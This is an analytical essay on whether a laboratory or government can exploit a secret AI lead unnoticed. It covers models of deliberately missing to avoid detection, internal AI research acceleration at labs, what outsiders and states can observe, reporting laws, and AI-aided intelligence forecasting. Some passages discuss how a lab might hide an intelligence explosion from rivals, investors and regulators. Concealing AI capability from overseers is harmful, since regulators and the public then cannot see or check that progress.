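With the distribution Beta(1, 3) and a threshold of 1/2, the rival's estimate starts at 1/4. One hit raises it to 2/5 and a second to 3/6, which is exactly the threshold. A third hit would raise it to 4/7, and the rival would leave. If the holder misses on purpose instead, the estimate falls to 3/7, and the next hit brings it back to 4/8. Each hit after the first two therefore requires one deliberate miss. Over a hundred rounds, a holder who never crosses the threshold can score 51 times, while one who takes every hit scores three times before the rival leaves.

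A holder who cares little about the future should still take the third hit. Let *δ* be the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. Crossing the threshold earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Missing once, scoring in the next round and crossing the threshold in the round after that earns *δ* + *δ*², which is more than 1 when *δ* is greater than about 0.618. The same choice recurs each time the holder reaches the threshold, so a patient enough holder never crosses it.

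Hiding requires many more deliberate misses against a warier rival. If the threshold is 1/10, each additional hit needs nine deliberate misses, and hiding indefinitely is worthwhile only if *δ* is above about 0.93. Against a very suspicious rival, most holders would do better to take what they can and accept being caught.

### Real stakes and real observers

Axelrod assumed that the stakes don't depend on whether the holder uses the resource. That is reasonable for a general waiting to see where the enemy will attack, but less so for a laboratory, which partly sets the stakes by choosing its own research problems.

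Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev never define stakes properly, and that in a polarised political climate every situation seems high stakes. They add that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, whereas Axelrod and Iliev draw them independently each year. In Paulson and Griffin's own model, gains and losses change over time, and when both shrink at steady rates, the holder should use the weapon either immediately or never. They also simulate gains that vary randomly over time, and conclude that large swings favour early use. But they chose the best date in each simulated run after seeing the whole run, which no real holder could do.

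They also complain that the original model leaves out the losses that follow discovery, such as a diplomatic quarrel. Axelrod and Iliev do say that such losses belong in *G*(*T*), and that whoever launched Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, may not have given them enough weight. If the holder also loses 2 points to reprisals with every use, the best threshold in the example with *S* = 0.1 and stakes of 1 to 6 rises from 3 to 4, and the resource's value falls from 4.29 to 2.52.

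The probabilities *S* and *P* are hard to measure, though Paulson and Griffin think there is enough history to estimate them. Axelrod and Iliev offer two benchmarks from computer security. The average zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, lasts 312 days. Over three years, other people independently found only 3 to 5% of the flaws in two web browsers.

If discovery is equally likely on any day, the first figure implies an *S* of about 0.3 over a year, and the second implies a *P* above 0.98. The true *S* is probably higher, because the average covers only attacks that someone eventually noticed. Nobody has comparable figures for hidden AI leads.

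A rough estimate may be good enough for the holder. In the table's example with *S* = 0.1 and stakes of 1 to 6, thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 give values within 4% of one another. A bad choice loses more with the uneven stakes, where a holder who acts every year gives up almost 30% of the value.

The weakest assumption in Wang's model, as the paper acknowledges, is that the rival only counts hits. After the first two hits, the best strategy against a threshold of 1/2 is to alternate misses and hits, a pattern any attentive person would notice. Missing at random would look more natural, but the holder would score less often, because they would have to stay further below the threshold to allow for chance runs of hits.

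People are good at feigning ignorance and bad at spotting it. Mazor et al. (2026) had 1,001 people play Battleship or Hangman, both normally and while pretending not to know a solution they had been shown. In Battleship, the pretenders needed almost exactly as many guesses as honest players. Other participants who watched replays identified the pretenders 51% of the time, no better than chance. But a simple statistical program using only three measures of each player's performance was right 72% of the time for Battleship and 60% for Hangman. The pretenders' games varied too little, with too few very lucky or unlucky ones. Someone hiding a secret from an observer who keeps records would therefore have to imitate bad luck as well as average luck.

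People also find it hard to resist using a secret advantage. *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (2023), the experiment by Lee that inspired Wang's model, used a two-stage game of hide-and-seek in which some players could spy on their opponents. A spy who won the first stage made the opponent suspicious and risked losing the second. Many spies failed to hold back, even though using their advantage early cost them money and they mostly predicted their opponents' suspicion correctly. They improved only moderately with practice.

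### How an AI lead differs from a broken cipher

If the Germans had learned that Bletchley Park was reading their Enigma messages and changed their ciphers, the Allies would have had to start again. A superior AI system, by contrast, runs on its holder's own computers, so unless a rival sabotages it, it can analyse reports or design chips just as well after the rival discovers it.

A holder that uses its secret advantage loses the benefit of its rivals' complacency. Axelrod and Iliev describe a similar loss in their one example that doesn't involve computers. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which then controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which are used in electronics and cars, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. China never admitted a political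 motive, but the timing left little doubt that it had one. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China.

China kept its mines, but its customers no longer trusted it as a supplier. When it restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, foreign carmakers soon ran short. Axelrod and Iliev therefore went too far when they concluded that China had lost the ability to coerce others in this way and should have saved it for a bigger dispute. Countries can know about a rival's advantage and still be unable to remove it quickly.

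Wang notes the same pattern in American financial sanctions. Everyone knows that the United States can impose them, but using them too often encourages its adversaries to depend less on the American economy. Rivals who discovered a large AI lead could similarly spend more on their own research, guard their networks more closely, or try to steal the model.

The first formula can account for this difference if *S* is replaced by *S* + *r*(*P* − *S*), where *r* is the fraction of the resource's value that the holder keeps after discovery. For a cipher that the enemy replaces at once, *r* is close to 0. If *r* is 1/2, the best policy in the example with *S* = 0.1 and stakes of 1 to 6 is to act on everything except a 1, and the value rises from 4.29 to 6.14. The holder of an AI lead can therefore gain by acting more often than a codebreaker with the same chance of being found out.

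Some of the advantages an AI provides, like a broken cipher, can be lost once a rival discovers them. If the AI finds a software flaw, the defenders can fix it once they notice an intrusion, and the holder has to look for another. If the AI infers a rival's intentions from public behaviour, a rival that knows about the system can behave misleadingly. Wang cites a study by Barrachina and colleagues in which a company considering entry to a market spies on the dominant firm. Greater accuracy helps the spy when only the spy knows how accurate the spying is. When both companies know, the dominant firm benefits from being watched because it can shape what the spy sees.

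The holder of a secret advantage may even want its rivals to know about it. Green and Long write in *Conceal or Reveal* that a secret military capability can't impress an adversary who is unaware of it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt that the adversary can counter it, which could be true of an AI lead too large for anyone to close quickly. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can provoke rivals into spending on defences against something they don't fully understand. Jensen writes in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that revealing a secret capability in a crisis can take the place of military action. Codebreakers seldom have this option, because a government that announces it can read a cipher usually loses that ability.

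Saving an AI lead for a major crisis also makes sense only if the lead will last until then, and it may not. If rivals are only a few months behind and the holder can't stay ahead of them, the lead probably won't exist in a year even if the holder never uses it. Axelrod and Iliev find that when *S* is half of *P* and *P* is below about 0.5, the holder should act however low the stakes are.

Using a lead may also prolong it, because a laboratory that uses its best model for AI research might stay ahead longer than one that leaves the model idle. *S* would then be greater than *P*, and the loss from use, *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, would be negative. In that case the laboratory should use the model for research all the time, even if the work leaves some trace.

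## Can a lab speed up its own AI research unnoticed?

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code to test it, train a small model with the change, measure the results, and put whatever works into the next full-size training run. A capable model can help at every step. At Anthropic, Claude writes and reviews code, runs experiments, generates training data and automates evaluations. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The result of this work is a better model, which customers and rivals need not encounter until the company sells it.

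In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor.) The agents write research code, watch training runs and fix faults, but do very little high-level planning. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them, changes that only people inside the company could have noticed.

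Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If coding is 80% of research and becomes ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 3.6 times faster. Even instant coding would make it at most five times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, Claude now produces so much code that human review holds up the rest of the work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing what to try next is another slow step, though models are getting better at it. In an Anthropic test summarised by gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

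### What shows from outside

Outsiders can watch what goes into the research and what eventually comes out.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre size and power | Roughly how much computing a site can do | Which models run there, and for whom |
| Chip purchases | How fast a company is adding computing | Whether the chips serve customers or research, and how much more computing the company rents |
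| Hiring | Which skills a company is short of | Whether a hiring freeze reflects automation or thrift |
| Publications | What a company is willing to share | Results it keeps back |
| Release pace | The least its models can do | How good its unreleased models are |
| Spending | The scale of its plans | How much progress the money buys |

The biggest unknown is how a lab divides its computing power between customers and its own research. Satellite photos, building permits and power contracts can give a fair idea of the total. But the forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a data centre serving weak models to consumers looks very similar to one running powerful agents for the company itself.

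Something similar happened at OpenAI in August. The company restricted its Astra model to more secure computers after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability, and in the following week the computing it gave to Astra-class models for one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, implying that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone monitoring electricity use would have missed the abrupt change in how OpenAI was using its best model.

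Subtracting customers' use from the total doesn't help much either. Suppose outsiders estimate a laboratory's total computing at 100 units, give or take 10, and its customers' use at 60, give or take 20. Research could then be using anywhere from 10 to 70 units. Customers' use is harder to estimate than the total because outsiders would have to know how many requests the company handles and how much computing each one takes. A laboratory could also serve its customers with small models that need little computing, which would free most of its chips for research.

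### Flyorov and the missing papers

A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In early 1942 Flyorov, then serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. The American journals had almost nothing on nuclear fission, and the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

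He was right. American physicists had been holding back fission papers since 1940 to keep them from Germany. This kept the results secret, but the absence of papers revealed that the Americans were interested in fission.

Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than legend has it. By the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence had already obtained a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb, probably from John Cairncross. The Soviet government gave the order to resume uranium research in September 1942. Flyorov also couldn't tell from his evidence how far the Americans had got, who didn't run their first reactor until that December.

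Secret AI research would be harder to detect from missing papers than the American fission work was. Flyorov could infer something from the gap only because physicists had published freely until 1940 and then stopped. AI companies have withheld the details of their best models for years. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size. AI companies also publish a great deal on other subjects, so a company that kept one discovery secret would leave no obvious gap. The Americans could have hidden theirs in the same way, by continuing to publish unimportant fission papers.

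### What the laboratories have measured

Public tests of released models are a poor guide to how fast a company is working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges that these tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes evidence from inside the companies. Most of the inside evidence that is now public was released by the companies voluntarily.

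In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

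One weakness of the method is that it relies on Claude to assess its own role. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index also measures how people and AI divide the work, so the 26% share does not show how much faster the work goes.

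In the same month, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. It reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in on over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

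Neither measure answers the question that matters most for a lead, which is whether progress has sped up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and when automation plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic reported in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

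In May, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report on the subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR's researchers eleven weeks inside the company. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

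The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The polls and the estimate needn't conflict, because by Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would only double the overall pace if the rest went no faster.

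If Anthropic's rivals had stayed at the old pace, doubling its own pace would add twelve months to its lead every year. A speedup of 1.3 times would add less than four months, and a speedup of 3 times would add two years. The rivals use agents too, so the real gain must be smaller. The range from 1.3 to 3 is wide even though METR could see internal data and interview staff, and outsiders without that access would estimate the speedup less accurately.

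Released models would probably not have revealed the acceleration. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the faster pace appears only when one counts unreleased models. From the public models alone, an observer could just as well have concluded that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued as before.

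The pace of releases can even mislead outsiders about whether a lab is speeding up or slowing down. By the end of November, Google had released four frontier models in about six weeks, while Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anyone counting releases would have thought Anthropic was slowing down.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so rivals learned that Anthropic had sped up but not how. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would give others a roadmap for going faster.

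Anthropic later told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, then, on 10 November, that it had met it, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this conclusion on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

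Both statements to shareholders appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, where Rai found another sign. At list prices, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude passed its monthly staff costs, excluding share awards, in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what could affect the shares' value, but a laboratory funded privately or by a government has no such duty.

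### Reasons to hide it, and obstacles

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicised the speed-up in their AI research, but a company further ahead might not. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab may keep quiet about its progress to slow the race, since rivals who can't see a leader have less reason to hurry. They quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, whose advantage came from a capability that only a few people understood and used.

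*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a much larger secret than a doubling. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon surpass people in every important field. The essay's author thinks a company might hide one to keep rivals from working harder, to keep foreign spies away from the model, or to avoid being shut down or taken over by its own government. The author considers this somewhat unlikely but possible, and discusses five objections.

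One objection is that a company may need customers, because their use of a model helps to train the next one. The company could keep selling weaker models, although what customers do with a weak model may teach it little about improving a strong one. Another objection is that the company would use too much computing power and energy to hide. The reply is that it would build most of its data centres before the intelligence explosion began, for apparently ordinary purposes, and that the explosion itself might last only months.

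Money is a bigger obstacle, since investors want to see users and revenue. The author guesses that the project would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Private companies have raised comparable sums before, including $54 billion for the Gorgon gas project in Australia. Sales of weaker models could cover some of the cost. But Anthropic's prospectus shows that raising money from the public can force a company to disclose facts it would want to hide.

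Employees might also leak the secret. The author replies that AI systems could replace many of them, leaving fewer people able to leak it, and that a company can monitor an AI worker completely and erase its memory.

The last objection is that foreign intelligence agencies would find out anyway, which would give a government less reason to run the project covertly. The essay has no direct reply to this.

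A reader objected that an explosion of this kind implies a sudden jump in ability. The author answered that progress could be smooth inside the company and still look sudden from outside. If a laboratory released models as often as before while its research sped up, each release would bring a larger improvement than the previous one. Those growing improvements would be a sign of the speedup, but they would be visible only when the laboratory released something.

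### Can a rival state see it?

States are better equipped than competitors to detect a secret speedup, but they may still get it wrong. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which the United States and China would each deter the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. The threat works only if each side can tell how close the other is to dominance.

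The article objects that chips, computing and data centres are the easiest things for states to count but unreliable guides to AI progress, because better algorithms or training methods can produce a leap without any new buildings. China might alarm Washington needlessly by stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might find a powerful new design that American agencies miss. A breakthrough could also arrive faster than analysts can interpret the signs, and the work goes on in many laboratories at once.

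Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and rival developers in January 2025 because it had needed far less computing than comparable American models. But DeepSeek had published a detailed technical report on the model underlying R1 a month earlier, so at least part of the surprise came from inattention, which weakens the example.

Spies could learn more about a speed-up than satellites could. According to the article, American labs are poorly protected, and China is better placed to infiltrate them than the United States is to infiltrate Chinese labs. An American lab might therefore hide a speed-up from the public and its domestic competitors but not from Chinese intelligence.

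### What the law makes laboratories report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

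The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's records law. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk concerns mass casualties and damage above $1 billion, from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. It doesn't cover how much AI is speeding up a company's research. A developer must publish a detailed report on each new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a company could obey the law in full while hiding a large lead.

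The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. A recital, which guides how courts read the Act, excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that helps build next year's commercial model is essential to a product. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts before SB 53 passed and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to cover internal use.

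OpenAI wants the law to go further and make companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that Congress should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would need to know when a company finished training a model and how it then used the model, and outsiders can't see either.

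## Can better intelligence analysis and strategic advice stay hidden?

A government that uses a superior AI to analyse intelligence has nothing to release, whereas an AI company that speeds up its research eventually has to sell a better model to profit from it. The government's system works on reports, intercepts and photographs that it already holds, and a few officials read the results. Rivals can see only the decisions that the analysis changes, and they rarely learn the reasons for them.

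Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read. In *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, Skiadas (2025) repeats the decades-old scholarly view that strategic surprise comes more often from putting existing information together badly than from lacking it. An AI that read everything might notice that a railway timetable, a prisoner's remark and an order for bridging equipment, filed in three different offices, all pointed to the same river crossing. It could also estimate the probabilities of future events and the results of each of a leader's options, and play an opponent to show planners how that opponent might respond.

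Commercial AI systems already do some of this work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7% and gave its reasons. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with a similar firm called Preseen, estimates that an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

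Systems like these search the web, which leaves a record on the websites they visit. An agency that used one only on its own files would not leave even that record.

### How good AI forecasters are

Forecasting contests give the best public evidence of this ability, because anyone can compare the predictions with what happened. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a website where people put probabilities on future events. The Cup's hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

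AIs finished first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. An ability this cheap wouldn't show up in anyone's budget, but rivals could build the same thing, so it would make a poor hidden lead.

The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter test that compares bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the Pros forecast 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' answers so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, and did the same with the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

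*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score per question against the Pros since the tests began. Zero would mean equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
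| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck, though that does not prove the teams were equal. The Pros still did better as individuals, taking the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' results on the institute's benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Some of the benchmark's questions concern regular data series such as share prices, while others come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events. A system from the firm Cassi AI ranked above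 the superforecasters on the questions from prediction websites, which no AI had done before. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the people in the comparison had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. It also suspected the AI systems of repeating market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the testers gave it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August had reliably beaten the market price supplied with each question.

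An AI that forecasts well partly by reading market prices would do worse at intelligence work, because no market covers what a rival's cabinet will secretly decide next week. Copying probably doesn't explain all of the bots' success, though, since they came close to the Pros without seeing their forecasts. These contests also include only systems whose makers chose to enter them, so a government or laboratory hiding a far better forecaster could stay out.

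### AI in intelligence agencies and military staffs

Agencies now talk openly about using AI for analysis. On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments, edit text and flag trends, and expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no human helped write the report. The speech confirmed to rivals that the CIA uses AI but revealed little about how good that AI is.

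Governments also buy forecasts. The British startup Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A supplier may learn what worries its client from the client's questions, so purchased advice is probably harder to keep secret than advice from a government's own computers.

The US Air Force has published the most detailed numbers, from a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in 2025, officers and AI tools planned attacks on listed targets using only the aircraft and weapons assigned to them. The human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all the AI's plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the tools were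 as accurate as the humans and claims that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

In the third experiment, AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This comparison favors the AI because it sets the best of several systems against typical human performance. The Air Force was also reporting on its own experiment. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. A plan to strike known targets is also much easier to check than advice on whether to go to war.

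### How many good decisions give a lead away?

No study has measured how quickly good decisions would reveal a hidden AI lead, so this calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 1% chance that a government has such a lead, and it judges each of the government's decisions right or wrong. The government would be right half the time without the lead and 70% of the time with it.

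Each right decision multiplies the odds of a hidden lead by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The odds start at 1 to 99. To be 95% sure, the rival needs odds of 19 to 1, which is 99 × 19 = 1,881 times higher. If *q* is the share of decisions that the government gets right with AI, the number needed is about

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 1881}{q\ln\frac{q}{0.5}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5}}$$

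For *q* = 0.7 this gives 7.54/0.082, or about 92 decisions. If the AI raises the success rate to 95%, the rival needs only about 15. The last column of the table covers the case where the rival thinks a government with good human analysts would be right 60% of the time.

| Right decisions with AI | Decisions needed if the rival expects 50% without AI | Decisions needed if the rival expects 60% without AI |
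|---|---|---|
| 60% | 374 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 92 | 349 |
| 80% | 39 | 82 |
| 95% | 15 | 23 |

These numbers vary a good deal with luck. In the case that takes 92 decisions on average, the rival would usually become sure after 50 to 140. Professional scorekeepers also struggle with samples of this size. Metaculus could not tell which of its two teams was better after 99 questions, and *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, has only marginal statistical power after 50 rounds.

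A rival also has to judge which decisions were right, and a good decision can turn out badly. If the rival misjudges one decision in five, a government that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 62% of the time, and the number of decisions the rival needs rises from 92 to about 260.

A cabinet that made four comparable decisions a year would take almost four years to make 15 of them and 23 years to make 92, far longer than an AI lead of several months. Convoys sailed much more often, with about fifty in the North Atlantic during the two months of 1941 when the British read everything. A German analyst who expected half the convoys to escape if the cipher was secure, and 95% if it was broken, would have needed about 15 convoys to conclude that it was probably broken. Even an analyst who had put the chance of a broken cipher at one in a million would have needed only about 34. The Germans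 saw enough convoys to reach that conclusion, but they had other explanations for the escapes.

A single strange decision can be stronger evidence of AI advice than dozens of ordinary good ones. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. If an observer thought a machine would choose such a move one time in ten, seeing it would multiply the odds that the player was a machine by a thousand. Governments have no such statistics for foreign policy, and a brilliant decision may look foolish for years. Still, a government that followed advice no human adviser would give would run a greater risk of detection than the table suggests.

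Acting on predictions of an opponent's moves is similarly risky, because the opponent knows what it had planned. The Germans grew suspicious within days of Montgomery's well-timed defence of Medenine. A government that uses AI to avoid an economic mistake gives its rivals much less to compare with their own secrets.

### What the advice cannot do

Analysis can't recover information that nobody collected. The decrypts before the Coventry raid did not name the target, and better analysis of them alone could not have identified it. Some events may be unpredictable even with excellent data. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times, and nobody knows what the equivalent limit is for politics.

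An AI that reads everything will also read false information planted by the enemy. In 1943, the German high command prepared to defend Greece because it believed forged letters. A better analyst might have noticed the forgery, but might also have found more reasons to believe it.

Leaders want to know what will happen if they do one thing or another, and AI is worse at predicting this than at ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts there believe the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters.

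Even a good answer to such a question may mislead. A party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already weak, so a bad economy after its victory does not show that the victory caused it. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test whether AI can tell cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real war.

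Leaders can also ignore good advice, especially if they don't know where it came from. In April 1941 Churchill warned Stalin that German armoured divisions had begun moving towards southern Poland. He had learned this from Enigma but attributed it to a trusted agent. Stalin suspected that the British wanted to draw him into their war, and the German invasion in June surprised him. Hiding the source of a warning can remove the best reason to believe it, so officials who receive an AI's conclusions under another name may also dismiss them.

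Rivals can make the advice less useful by changing their behaviour. If an AI predicts an attack and the government reinforces the border, the rival may cancel the attack. The government then can't tell whether the prediction was right.

The government's leaders need about as many decisions as the rival does to learn whether the AI is right 70% of the time or only 50%. Unlike the rival, they can test it privately on hundreds of smaller events. But an AI that forecasts oil prices and elections well might still give poor advice about a war.

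Until they have such a record, users may have to judge the AI by how convincing it sounds. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal that gives only the author's views, warns that analysts may put too much weight on AI assessments because they sound authoritative. She adds that current practice doesn't establish how an agency should validate a machine's judgments, and that AI may push analysts towards the same mainstream interpretation. An AI that did so would be telling its users what they already believed. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, advise the US Air Force to guard against analysts losing their own skills, which they would need to notice the AI's mistakes.

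Agencies disagree about the quality of human analysis too, sometimes years later. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports after an advisory board reviewed hundreds from the past decade. The agency said the 19 fell short of its analytic standards and were not politically independent, but critics could make the same charge against the review. An AI's advice on a politically divisive question would face similar arguments, whatever its record.

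### Must good advice change visible decisions?

Strategic advice can be valuable without giving rivals anything to see. Advice has value only if it changes what someone does, or would have changed it had the advice been different, but the change does not have to be visible. For example, a government might drop a secret plan to invade a neighbour because its AI predicts a disaster. It may gain more from that decision than from any other that year, yet a rival that never knew of the plan would see no change.

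Other improved decisions are visible but look ordinary. If a government has two reasonable options and the AI shows which is better, a rival sees a choice that any competent government might have made. The rival can detect the advantage only from a long record of such choices.

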